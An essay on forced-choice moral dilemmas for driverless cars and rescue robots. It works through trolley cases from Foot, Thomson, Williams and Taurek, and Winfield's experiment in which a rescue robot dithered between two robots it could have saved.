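# Forced-choice moral dilemmas for autonomous machines under time pressure and incomplete information

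## Trolley problems and what makes a choice forced

A forced choice is a situation in which every available option, including doing nothing, leads to serious harm, and time runs out whether or not the agent decides. Philosophers have discussed such situations for decades, mostly through stories about runaway trams. The stories now interest engineers and lawyers too, because driverless cars, rescue robots and other autonomous machines (those that act without a human directing each move) could face a forced choice with nobody able to step in. Unlike most drivers who swerve in a panic, the designers of such a machine have settled its response in advance, intentionally or not, because it follows from software they wrote or trained long before.

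Machines raise complications that trolley problems leave out. A machine may know one of the people in danger, and someone must then decide whether it may favour that person. It may lack relevant facts. It may also fail to choose, which could itself be morally wrong.

Researchers disagree about how often self-driving cars will face trolley problems. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a paper on teaching self-driving systems from human judgements, describes every junction where a collision is imminent as in some form a trolley problem. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the field, doubts that any driver or driverless car will ever have to solve one. That doubt seems right for pure cases, which have two clear-cut options and certain deaths. But the philosopher Fiona Woollard, following her colleague Geoff Keeling, argues in *The New Trolley Problem* that pure cases are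 still worth studying because they help identify which features of a crash matter morally, which designers need to know even if no car ever faces a trolley problem.

### The driver, the bystander and the footbridge

The usual starting point is Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot compares the driver with a judge. Rioters hold five hostages and will kill them unless the judge produces the culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who the culprit is, but the judge could save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one death would save five people, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and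 are appalled at the thought of the judge framing anybody.

Foot argues that our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to help them. The driver will injure someone on either track, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge must either injure one man or fail to help five others, so he should follow the stricter duty and not injure the one. Later writers describe the driver as choosing between killing one and killing five, and the judge as choosing between killing one and letting five die.

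Foot offered this in place of an older Catholic doctrine, double effect, which sometimes permits causing a death as a foreseen side effect but forbids aiming at it. Double effect also gives the expected verdicts on the driver and the judge, so Foot tested it on another case. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. That patient's death would be only a side effect, of no use to the doctors, yet making the gas still seems wrong. She concluded that whether one injures someone in order to help others matters much more than whether one aims at the death.

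Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, produced a case that this account does not cover. The driver has seen the five, stamped on the brakes, found that they do not work, and fainted. A passer-by is standing next to a switch that would send the trolley onto a side track, where there is one workman. If the bystander leaves the switch alone, he kills nobody; he lets five people die. If he throws it, he kills one. On the principle that killing one is worse than letting five die, he must keep his hands off the switch. Thomson thought that he may throw it, and took this to show that the principle is false. (She changed her mind about the bystander in 2008.)

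In the footbridge case, someone on a bridge over the track can stop the trolley only by dropping a very heavy weight in front of it, and the only one available is a fat man leaning over the railing. Pushing him would also kill one person and save five, but everyone Thomson asked said it would be wrong.

Thomson proposed that the bystander may turn the trolley because doing so makes a threat already heading for five people threaten one instead, and turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. Pushing a man off a bridge does infringe his rights, even if he lands unhurt. This proposal fits the verdicts, though Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should contain such an exemption.

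### Killing, letting die and doing nothing

Some philosophers deny that the difference between killing and letting die matters in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the classic argument, from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones goes to drown his own young cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing as such is no worse than letting die.

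Warren Quinn's reply, in the same entry, is that the distinction between killing and letting die concerns what it takes to justify an act. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so the two may well be equally bad, but it can still take a much stronger reason to justify killing than to justify letting die. This looks like the right answer here, since an agent in a trolley case always has a serious reason to act, and the question is whether that reason is good enough.

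Letting die also differs from doing nothing. Thomson noticed that a driver who sits with his hands in his lap still drives his trolley into the five and kills them. Foot gave the example of an actor who fails to turn up. He spoils the performance, and it would be odd to say that he merely allowed it to be spoiled. A car that stays in its lane may therefore have done more than let something happen.

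Woollard tests this with a driverless car that is taking a passenger to hospital down a very narrow road when it finds a pedestrian trapped in front of it. If the car stops, the passenger will die because of the delay; if it carries on, it will crush the pedestrian. She thinks the car obviously must stop, and that the simplest explanation is that carrying on counts as doing harm. She also argues that an empty car has less justification for not helping than a person does. People may often refuse to help when helping would require a great sacrifice, because their bodies are their own. An empty car has no such body, and requiring it to help need not require anyone to use their body for others. Nobody has quite the same relationship to a driverless car as a driver has to an ordinary one, and Woollard suspects that society will partly have to negotiate whose act a driverless crash is.

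### The four parts of a forced choice

William James, in *The Will to Believe*, had already called an option "forced" when there is no possibility of not choosing. The choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one is avoidable, because one can stay at home. The choice between accepting a truth and going without it is forced, because anyone who declines to choose has gone without it. James was writing about religious belief, and his examples are forced by logic, whereas the driver's choice in the tram stories is forced by time, because the tram will reach the junction whether or not he has decided.

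Four things define a forced choice for a machine: the actions physically open to it, the default outcome if it does nothing, the deadline after which that outcome can no longer be changed, and what it knows about the people, the odds and its own abilities. Thomson's bystander can throw the switch or leave it. By default, five people die. His deadline is the moment the trolley passes the switch, and Thomson stipulates everything he needs to know. A change to any of these four things can remove the dilemma. Working brakes add an option, for example, and a longer stretch of track may leave time to shout a warning.

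Foot and Thomson deliberately fixed the facts of their cases, though both knew that real situations are less certain. Foot remarked that the man on the narrow track would hardly ever be certain to die, since he might find a foothold and cling to the tunnel wall. Thomson said that the bystander runs a "moral risk", because for all he knows the five are Mafia members dressed as workmen who have tied the sixth man to the side track, hoping someone will turn the trolley onto him. Philosophers can set such doubts aside, but a machine with a partial view of a dark road and two seconds to act has to choose under that uncertainty.

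The trolley cases are *sacrificial dilemmas*, forced choices in which saving some people requires killing someone who was otherwise safe. A *rescue dilemma* is a forced choice between people already in danger, of whom the agent can save only some. Foot's essay also includes a rescue dilemma, in which a patient needs a hospital's whole supply of a scarce drug, and then five others arrive who each need a fifth of it. Foot thought it obvious that the five should have the drug. G. E. M. Anscombe disagreed in a short reply printed directly after Foot's essay. She argued that giving the drug to the one patient wrongs none of the five, because none of them was owed it. She held that a boatman who rescues a single person from one rock while several people wait on another also wrongs no one, provided that he is not acting out of contempt for them.

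Whoever is right about the numbers, neither the doctor nor the boatman kills anyone. The prohibition on killing, which largely explains the verdicts in the trolley cases, does not apply to a rescue. So we can learn very little from a verdict on the footbridge case about whom a lifeboat should pick up first.

### Three ways of not deciding

A machine can end up not choosing in three ways, which are easy to confuse because they may look the same to an observer.

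*Indecision* is failing to choose any option, even doing nothing, before the deadline. For example, a rescue drone might keep recalculating which of two swimmers to fly to until both have gone under. An *inaction rule* is a rule, fixed in advance, to let the default outcome happen in a forced choice. A driverless tram follows such a rule if it stays on its present track whenever there are people on both tracks. *Abstention* is openly declining to choose, or passing the choice to a human, as when a hospital program reports that it will not rank two patients and pages the doctor on duty.

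Someone considered forced choices and chose the tram's inaction rule, but the drone may be indecisive because nobody considered them. The result of abstention depends heavily on the deadline. If the doctor answers the page in time, she makes the choice; otherwise, the patients get the default outcome, as they would under inaction or indecision. Philosophers disagree on the separate question of whether any of the three is a moral failing.

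### Fixed rules and expected harm

If the machine does choose, one method is to minimise *expected harm*, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity, added up over everyone affected. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but does not specify how to combine them.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a van's brakes have failed. If it keeps straight on, it has a 30% chance of killing a pedestrian. If it swerves, it has a 10% chance of killing a cyclist and a 50% chance of breaking its passenger's arm. A death scores 100 and a broken arm scores 5.

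- Straight on: 0.30 × 100 = 30
- Swerve: (0.10 × 100) + (0.50 × 5) = 12.5

The van swerves, but it would keep straight on if the cyclist's risk of death were above 27.5%, so a poor estimate of one probability can change who gets hit. The choice also depends on the scores, which no sensor can supply, so somebody had to decide that a death is twenty times as bad as a broken arm.

A machine that follows fixed rules instead checks each option against requirements written in advance, such as "never steer towards someone who was not already in danger", and discards any that fail. The two designs choose differently in the footbridge case. If the deaths are certain, pushing the man results in one death and standing still results in five, so a machine that only minimises expected harm pushes him. Its calculation leaves out the fact that he was safe and that the machine had to shove him. *Crash Algorithms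 for Autonomous Cars* criticises a simple harm-minimising rule on these grounds, arguing that it misses the distinctions that Foot and Thomson drew. A designer could add a penalty for killing, but deciding how large to make it would raise the trolley problem again.

Designers may build something close to a harm-minimiser without intending to. Reinforcement learning trains a machine by giving it numerical rewards. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that putting numbers on the outcomes of actions fits naturally with consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong.

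Fixed rules can fail in situations that nobody foresaw. *Accounting for Context* (2026) gives the example of a rule that bars vehicles from a park to protect people on foot, and so keeps out an ambulance. Another of its examples uses Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may neither injure a human nor, through inaction, let one come to harm. A rescue robot that applied this law literally might stop a bystander from performing an emergency tracheostomy, which is a cut into a victim's windpipe so that the victim can breathe. The law is even less useful in a forced choice where someone comes to harm whatever the robot does, because no option satisfies it and it does not rank the violations. Rules are still valuable when there is no time to estimate anyone's chances, because a machine can often apply a rule without doing so.

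### Two people in a harbour

In this invented example, a rescue robot is patrolling a harbour when two people get into difficulty in the water, in opposite directions from it. One is a dock worker the robot has worked alongside for months, and the other is a stranger. Both will drown in 40 seconds, and the robot can reach only one in time. It does not know how long the stranger has been in the water.

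This is a rescue dilemma, since neither person is already safe. The robot can go to the acquaintance, go to the stranger or stay where it is, in which case both drown. Either rescue could save one person, so comparing the number of lives saved does not help. A robot that minimises expected harm needs to estimate each person's chance of surviving once it has pulled them out, and the stranger's chance may depend on how long they have been in the water, which the robot does not know. It could assume an average time, assume the worst, or treat the two people as equally likely to live, and these assumptions may lead to different choices. A robot with fixed rules needs one that covers acquaintances. The rule might require *impartiality*, so that no personal characteristic or relationship influences who is saved, or it might permit *partiality*, giving extra weight to someone because of a relationship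 to them. The robot could also call a human operator, who would have to assess the scene and answer with enough of the 40 seconds left for the robot to reach someone.

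## Whether refusing to choose is wrong, in the cases of Jim and the bystander

If the harbour robot stays where it is while two people drown, it is hard to see how its owners could defend it. Refusing to act seems easier to defend when the only way to help is to kill someone. Two well-known cases, those of Jim and the bystander, test how strong that defence is.

### Jim and the captain's offer

Bernard Williams described the first case in *Utilitarianism* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends the theory and Williams attacks it. Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, walks into a town square where soldiers have tied twenty villagers against a wall. The captain is about to have them shot as a warning to protesters. Because Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one villager. If he does, the other nineteen will go free. If he declines, a soldier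 called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the captives beg him to accept.

If Jim refuses, the man he would have shot dies anyway, along with nineteen others. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, concludes that Jim should shoot and, according to Williams, finds this obvious. Williams traced this confidence to a doctrine he called *negative responsibility*, which holds that people are as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do. For someone who accepts this doctrine, it makes no difference that Pedro would do the killing if Jim refused.

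Williams held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and he connected this with integrity. People build their lives around commitments, such as a hatred of cruelty or of killing, and many of their actions come from these. A utilitarian has to be ready to set aside any commitment whenever someone else's plans change which action would do the most good, as the captain's plan does in Jim's case. Williams called this demand an attack on a person's integrity "in the most literal sense". He also denied that Jim's refusal would make Pedro shoot, and said the captain would be lying if he told Jim that Jim had left him no alternative.

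If Jim refuses, he can be accused of self-indulgence, because he would be letting nineteen more people die to keep his own hands clean. Williams admitted that this charge is powerful, but pointed out that it treats Jim's horror as merely an unpleasant feeling, which would be trivial beside nineteen lives. Jim feels horror because he thinks that shooting the man would be wrong, and he cannot find out whether he is mistaken by comparing the unpleasantness of that feeling with the loss of nineteen lives. This is a good answer to the charge, though it does not show that Jim should refuse. Williams supposed that the utilitarian is "probably right" about Jim and objected mainly to the utilitarian's reasoning. *Utilitarianism and Obviousness*, a 2004 article, replies that a utilitarian can explain even our hesitation, because it is not obvious that utilitarianism is true.

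A machine in Jim's position would have to estimate the facts that Williams stipulated. Suppose, for illustration, that the captain has a 50% chance of keeping his word if the machine shoots, and a 50% chance of carrying out his threat if it refuses. Shooting leads to an expected 1 + (0.5 × 19) = 10.5 deaths and refusing to 0.5 × 20 = 10, so refusing is slightly better. If the captain is certain to carry out his threat, shooting is better as long as there is any chance he will keep his word. A machine might therefore be right to refuse because it suspects a bluff, a reason unrelated to integrity.

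A machine cannot use integrity as an excuse for refusing. A patrol robot that received the captain's offer would have no life built around a hatred of killing. Its engineers might, and one of them could refuse to write the code that lets it shoot. Williams describes a similar case, in which George, an unemployed chemist, objects to working on chemical weapons even though a more zealous man will take the job if he declines. Williams thought utilitarians were wrong to tell George to accept. An engineer's scruples can likewise be a good reason for her to leave a project, but they would be a weak justification to give the families of the nineteen for the robot's refusal to shoot.

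Most forced choices for machines also involve no one like Pedro. Williams based his distinction on the difference between one's own projects and someone else's. He expressly declined to base it on the difference between action and inaction, which he thought too unclear to rely on in very difficult cases. When a van's brakes fail, no one else's project causes the deaths, so even a human driver could not use Jim's excuse.

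The makers of a machine have one reason to refuse that Jim lacks, which is the precedent that accepting would set. Utilitarians sometimes worry about precedent, but Williams thought this irrelevant to a case as extraordinary as Jim's. The same software, however, may run in thousands of robots, and once hostage-takers learn that it accepts such offers, they can make more of them.

### Thomson changes her mind about the bystander

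Nobody is threatening Thomson's bystander, and the workman on the side track is safe unless the bystander acts, whereas the man Jim would shoot would be killed even if Jim refused. For decades Thomson still thought it permissible for the bystander to turn the trolley, but she argued against this in *Turning the Trolley* (2008).

Her argument starts from a case with three options. The bystander can throw the switch to the right, which kills one workman. He can throw it to the left, which kills him, since he is standing on that track. Or he can leave it alone, and five workmen die. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, and Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, both set out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

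1. Someone who wants to do a good deed, and can pay for it himself, may not make another person pay instead, other things being equal. So the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the workman when he could turn it onto himself.
2. Morality does not require him to give up his life for the five. So he may leave the switch alone.
3. Now remove the left-hand track, which restores the original case. If he would not have turned the trolley onto himself, he cannot decently think himself entitled to make the workman pay that price.
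4. If he would have turned it onto himself, that is his own generosity. The workman need not be as generous, and has not agreed to die.
5. Either way, the bystander must let the five die.

To support the first step, Thomson imagined someone who wants to give to Oxfam but steals another person's money to do it because he does not feel like spending his own. *The Trolley Non-Problem?*, on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, quotes the passage, in which she adds that the bystander's conduct would be markedly worse because the other person would lose his life. If her conclusion is right, her old counterexample to Foot fails, and the principle that killing one is worse than letting five die can stand.

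Shaver attacks step 3 by arguing that people with flawed characters can still do the right thing. Suppose the bystander is so selfish that he would not put up with a blackened toenail to save five people. He could hardly feel entitled to blacken someone else's, yet he ought to do it if that were the only way to save the five. Similarly, a president who dodged the draft when young may be badly placed to introduce conscription, but whether he should introduce it depends on the country's needs.

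Kamm's objections also bear on step 4. She argues that we may sometimes impose a loss on a person who has no duty to volunteer for it. For example, she thinks a bystander may put a shield around the five even if he knows that the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else. She also thinks a rescuer may throw a life preserver to five swimmers instead of one, though the one has no duty to give up his life for the others. Thomson could answer that this rescuer only lets someone die. Kamm objects that the argument about losses and consent would make his choice wrong too, so it cannot explain how killing differs morally from letting die.

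Shaver's toenail example seems to refute step 3. Step 4 is harder to dismiss, because the workman's lack of consent surely matters, but people who approved of turning the trolley knew all along that he had not consented. Thomson needs a further reason why his lack of consent should outweigh five deaths. In *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, Graham calls her later view illuminating but mistaken. *Shunted trolleys and other diversions* (2023) proposes that Foot's theory, with only minor revisions, can explain why the bystander may turn the trolley.

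Step 3 hardly applies to a machine. If a trackside robot can stop the trolley by rolling under its wheels, it should, since only hardware would be lost. If it cannot, turning the trolley onto the workman does not spare the robot's own life, because it has none. Step 4 still applies whether a person or a computer throws the switch, because the workman has agreed to nothing in either case.

It matters more whether the machine resembles the bystander or the driver. Thomson never extended her new verdict to drivers. In the 2008 paper she describes a motorist whose brakes fail with five people in front of him. He can steer right and kill one person, or left and kill himself. Like a trolley driver who does nothing, he kills the five if he lets go of the wheel. Thomson thought a driver in this position must steer towards the one if he will not sacrifice himself. On her account, a driverless car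 that holds its lane and hits five people has killed them, so its makers cannot defend a rule of inaction by citing the bystander case. An automatic controller for a railway switch is in the bystander's position and may have to leave the trolley alone.

Kamm doubts that even a driver must always turn the trolley, and she insists that he may not do just anything to avoid killing five. If he could stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples the man off the footbridge, pressing it would be wrong. This seems right, and it means a car designer could not simply program the rule "kill one rather than five".

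### Taurek's coin

The bystander must kill to save others. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that one should save as many people as possible even in a rescue dilemma, where nobody has to be killed and the answer may seem obvious. He returned to Foot's example of a scarce drug, in which one patient, whom he named David, needs the whole supply that could save five others.

If the drug belongs to David, Taurek thinks he may take it all without wronging any of the five. If someone told David that five deaths would be a worse thing than one, he could reasonably ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and none of the five stands to lose more than one life. Taurek argues that if David may save himself, someone else who owns the drug and cares about David may save him too, because the five have no more claim on that person's drug than they had on David's. He concludes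 that there is no general duty to save the larger group. If he had no special concern for anyone involved, Taurek would be inclined to toss a coin, which gives each of the six an even chance of living.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, made two main replies to Taurek. The first is that David's permission to save himself is *agent-relative*, meaning that he has it because he would lose his own life. A stranger who loses nothing either way does not have it. The second concerns adding up harms. Taurek objected that nobody experiences the sum of several people's suffering. Parfit answered that there can be more suffering without anyone feeling the total. Fifty headaches involve more suffering than one, whether one person has them all or fifty people have one each.

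Course notes from Pomona College raise a different difficulty. Taurek agrees that one must save a person stranded alone on a rock. But if one person is stranded on each of two rocks and a second person joins one of them, Taurek would still toss the coin. The newcomer's life now makes no difference, although it would have been reason enough for a rescue if he had been the only one in danger. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, considers one person against ten billion and argues that numbers are always relevant and may sometimes be decisive. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, observes that people have typically argued as if either numbers matter and one should save the five, or equal chances matter and one should toss a coin. A rescuer could give some weight to both by drawing one of the six names and giving David the drug only if his is drawn, which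 gives the five a five-in-six chance.

Parfit's first reply applies especially strongly to a rescue robot, which has no life of its own at stake and so has nothing like David's permission. Even if Taurek is right, his view doesn't support a robot that does nothing. He set that option aside in a footnote without arguing that it is wrong, but his coin toss ends with somebody getting the drug. A computer can make a random choice almost instantly, so a robot that cannot rank two swimmers has no excuse for leaving both in the water.

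Tossing a coin is harder to defend when the result could require the machine to kill. Shaver reports that Thomson rejected a coin toss for the bystander with three options, arguing that he may not impose a 50% risk of death on someone to do what he has no duty to do. She left open whether a blameless driver could toss a coin to choose between himself and the workman.

### Whether refusing leaves cleaner hands

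Some philosophers think that in a real dilemma a person is left with something to regret whatever he does. Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that when two obligations conflict, the one a person fails to meet does not disappear, even if he acted for the best. Ruth Barcan Marcus agreed in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), and thought that guilt could be appropriate whichever obligation he failed to meet. Philosophers usually call what is left over a *moral remainder*.

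The strict utilitarian in Smart and Williams regards Jim's bad feelings as irrational if he has brought about the better outcome, since having them achieves nothing. That seems too hasty. If Jim shoots, he surely owes the dead man's family something that he would not owe had he shot at a target, and he still owes it even though nineteen others survive.

The same reasoning counts against refusing. If Jim walks away, he has killed nobody, but the relatives of the nineteen can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented their deaths, so refusing leaves a remainder too. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die may reply that he is still less guilty than if he had killed. This is a serious position about the bystander, whose refusal protects a man who was not in danger, but it is much harder to believe about Jim, because all twenty captives die if he refuses.

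A switch controller cannot feel regret, so any moral remainder falls to the people responsible for it. They may owe the families an explanation and compensation, and may have to change the design. Marcus argued that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that they face fewer such conflicts. Engineers could apply this to a car by making it drive more slowly past schools or fitting a second set of brakes.

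### Why no robot can obey Asimov's First Law in these cases

Marcus also argued that rules can conflict in a particular case without being inconsistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if someone could obey all of them in some possible circumstances. Asimov's First Law meets this standard because, on an ordinary day, a robot can avoid both injuring anyone and letting anyone come to harm through inaction.

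Now put the robot beside the bystander's switch:

- It must either throw the switch or leave it alone.
- If it throws the switch, it injures the workman on the side track.
- If it leaves the switch alone, it allows five people to come to harm.
- So it breaks the law whatever it does.

Declining to choose does not help, because it leaves the switch as it is. An agent could obey either half of the law by itself, but together they rule out both options.

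The robot seems to have a duty to throw the switch and a duty to leave it, and philosophers disagree about what such a conflict means. The two duties lead to a contradiction if two principles hold: anyone who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both, and nobody ought to do the impossible. Williams rejected the first principle, so he could accept that both duties are real. He may be right about Jim, but the robot's controller still has to send one command to the switch.

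In *Specifying Agent Ethics*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) avoid the deadlock by using Asimov's laws to rank options. In their test case, a robot can intercept a person walking towards a dangerous object, and options that keep the person further from danger rank higher under the First Law. They used a program to check every possible ranking of two or three options. It confirmed that the robot would break the Third Law, which tells it to protect itself, only if every other option broke the First or the Second. They stress that this shows only that the robot follows its ranking, not that the ranking is the one people want.

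Their example put only one person in danger. With five people on one track and one on the other, designers would have to decide how to compare harms to different people, and the arguments of Thomson and Taurek would apply again. The software's notation can also favour one side. In their earlier work on uncrewed aircraft, the authors defined an ethical principle so that the aircraft treats it as unethical "to allow or cause" a violation. Anyone who adopts that definition treats killing and letting die alike, which is close to the negative responsibility that Williams attacked.

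### Whose act the default is

Williams suspected that people in Jim's position often just act, in a confused response to the situation, and that this is often a good thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory to capture. A designer cannot leave the choice unsettled, because the machine will do something in a forced choice and she has months to think about it.

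Dennis and Fisher say that the systems they study are not full moral agents, because the systems cannot decide for themselves what counts as right and wrong, and that the onus is therefore on the developer or deployer. Suppose a designer gives the railway controller an inaction rule, and the controller later leaves the switch alone while a trolley kills five people. Although the controller did nothing, the designer acted when she chose that rule. She foresaw this kind of case and could have written a different rule. Unlike a bystander who freezes, she cannot plead shock.

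The controller's designer is answerable for the default, but that does not mean she killed the five. The trolley would have hit them even if nobody had built the controller, so her choice was closer to declining to arrange a rescue. The designer of a driverless car that holds its lane is in a worse position, because the car itself is the danger.

Even someone who created a danger is not permitted to use every means of averting it. Kamm recalls Thomson's example of a surgeon who has caused five patients' organs to fail and can now save them only by cutting up a healthy sixth person. If he does not, he will have killed five people, but he still may not cut up the sixth. So showing that a default is somebody's act does not show that the machine should have killed to prevent it.

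One advantage of an inaction rule is that it is predictable. If controllers never turn a trolley onto a siding that looks empty, a worker there knows that they will not kill him to save someone else. But a rule can also produce defaults that its designers did not intend, as happened in Dennis and Fisher's model of a smart home. The house followed a version of the doctrine of double effect that forbade using anything bad as a means to something good. Dennis and Fisher gave a small negative score to having the lights on, because it uses electricity. When there was a fire at night, the occupants could not leave without light, so the lights counted as a bad means to a good end and the house did not evacuate the occupants.

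Another argument is that people have a claim not to be killed by a machine. One might treat this claim as a *side constraint*, which Kamm explains as a limit that takes priority over producing the greater good. The argument supports leaving the railway switch alone. It gives much less support to keeping a car in its lane, because the five people in front of the car have the same claim.

Finally, designers may have no authority to decide who dies. Kamm says that perhaps only a government may impose conscription, and one might say the same of a rule for turning trolleys. This worry is serious, but a designer who chooses inaction also decides who dies. Her lack of authority is a reason for a public body to choose the rule, whatever that rule is.

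### When not deciding is a failure

Of the ways a machine can fail to choose, indecision is the hardest to excuse. It is a failure whenever the machine could have improved on the default outcome but ran out of time. Even if the default was the best outcome available, the machine reached it by luck. The fault usually lies with designers who could foresee a close decision but provided no fallback, such as a random choice, for the last moment. If an operator ignored the makers' warnings and used the machine in conditions it could not handle, much of the fault is the operator's.

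An inaction rule is wrong in a rescue dilemma like the one in the harbour, where the robot could save someone without killing anyone. On Thomson's account, it is also wrong for a car that could turn away from five people towards one. The rule is defensible for a machine in the bystander's position, though Thomson's critics argue more convincingly that turning the trolley is also permissible. In Jim's case, the rule needs a special justification, such as discouraging hostage-takers, because otherwise it lets nineteen more people die and protects nobody. Whoever adopted the rule is responsible for it, which may be the manufacturer or a regulator that required it.

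Abstention can be right if a competent person has time to decide. Shaver similarly suggests that a bystander who thinks his own unwillingness to die disqualifies him from choosing could look for someone else to choose. An operator who is already watching the harbour might be able to decide in 40 seconds. Nobody could decide in two seconds, so a designer who knows that and still has the machine hand over the decision has written an inaction rule. If the operator had the time and the information and did not answer, the failure is hers, unless her employer had given her thirty other robots to watch.

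## A rescue robot that ran out of time deciding whom to save

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a laboratory test of a small wheeled robot that could head off other robots before they fell into a hole. When two were sent towards the hole at once, the rescuer had time to save one, but it was indecisive and kept changing course, and in 14 of 33 runs it saved neither. The other robots stood in for people, and the hole was a patch of floor that the rescuer's software treated as a hole. A full-sized rescue robot built the same way could fail in the same way.

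### How the consequence engine works

The rescuer had an ordinary controller that drove it towards a goal and around obstacles. Winfield and colleagues added a *consequence engine*, a simulator that tries out possible actions before the robot takes any of them. It works in a loop:

1. An overhead tracking system supplies the position and heading of every robot, and the engine copies these into the simulator.
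2. The engine picks a possible next action, which in the experiment meant driving to one of 30 points on a grid around the hole and the goal.
3. It simulates the next ten seconds, assuming that the other robots will carry on in a straight line at their present speed.
4. It scores the danger to the rescuer and to each of the others, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
5. Once it has tried every action, it applies a safety and ethical rule to the scores and passes the result to the controller.
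6. Half a second after it began, it starts again from the robots' new positions, keeping nothing from the previous round.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, enough to try 30 actions for ten seconds each. Simulating 20 seconds per action would have reduced that to 15 actions.

Winfield and colleagues explain the rule with a simplified example in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot has four options.

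| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here the person's scores differ, and the lowest is 4, so the robot goes ahead right and bumps into her, even though two other actions would have kept it out of harm. (In the trials a formula did the scoring. One term drew the robot towards its goal, and a stronger one, active only when danger was imminent, drew it towards whichever robot was at risk.)

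Winfield and colleagues say the rule looks much like Asimov's First Law, but they do not claim that it would satisfy an ethicist. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* (2015), Winfield reports that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper was willing to call the robot ethical in a limited sense, and pointed out that its design is based on consequentialist assumptions.

The rule does not cover a second person. Suppose someone else is heading for the hole from the other side. Going right scores 4 for her and 10 for him, and going left scores the reverse. Each action is the least dangerous for one of them, and the scores add up to 14 either way.

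### Three trials

In the first trial, the rescue robot was alone, and the direct route to its goal led into the hole. It avoided the hole every time.

The second trial added a robot that drove straight at the hole, which it could not sense. It could sense obstacles and would swerve around them, so the rescuer could save it by driving into its path. This worked in every run. In a typical run, the rescuer set off to intercept the other robot 4.0 seconds after the start and reached it at 5.6 seconds.

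In the third trial, Winfield and colleagues started two robots at equal distances from the hole. The rescuer saved at least one of them in about 58% of runs. Winfield writes in a blog post that it saved one robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

In one failed run, the engine detected danger to both robots at 5.7 seconds. At 7.6 seconds the rescuer still had not chosen either, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance. It then turned back towards its goal. It had spent nearly five seconds on the problem, three times as long as the whole interception took in the typical run with one robot, though the distances may have differed. Winfield, who studied the videos, thought there was clearly time to rescue one.

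The tracking system reported every robot's position throughout, so a lack of facts does not explain these failures. Winfield says they happened because the rescue robot "sometimes dithers". It started towards one robot, almost immediately detected the danger to the other, and turned. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) adds that this could happen because the engine ran continuously and could change the decision every half second.

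Starting afresh at each update had helped the engine in the second trial. The robot heading for the hole never drove in a perfectly straight line, and frequent updates corrected the engine's predictions as the rescuer got closer. With two robots to save, however, starting afresh meant that the engine kept no record of which one the rescuer had already set out to help.

Chance differences between runs in the robots' starting positions and times sometimes helped the rescuer. In some runs, the engine detected danger to one robot first, and because it updated only twice a second, the rescuer could start moving before the engine detected danger to the other. After saving one robot, the rescuer faced the same task as in the second trial, and three times it was quick enough to save the other as well.

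Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. Winfield says they also wanted to test the robot on a balanced dilemma. Leaving the rule out was sensible in an experiment, and it is how they discovered the dithering. These would be poor reasons to leave a tie-break out of a working rescue robot, since even choosing by coin toss, as Taurek suggested, would save somebody.

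### Commitment rules and tie-breaks

A robot can quickly run out of time by changing course. Suppose two swimmers are in opposite directions from it, each 8 seconds away, and both will go under after 12 seconds. Each reversal adds 2 seconds, counting the turn and the lost ground. The robot arrives after 8 seconds if it never reverses, after 10 if it reverses once, and after 12, just in time, if it reverses twice. With a third reversal it arrives after 14 seconds, when both swimmers have drowned. An engine that re-decides twice a second could order three reversals within the first two seconds.

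One remedy is a *commitment rule*, under which the robot keeps to its present course unless another is better by a set margin. Suppose the robot estimates each swimmer's chance of surviving if it reaches them, and both estimates fluctuate between 58% and 62%. Without a margin, the robot turns round whenever the other swimmer's estimate becomes higher. A margin of 10 percentage points prevents these reversals. The robot can still turn round if a lifeguard dives in beside the swimmer it is approaching, because going to the other swimmer is then much more useful. In that case it reverses once and arrives after 10 seconds.

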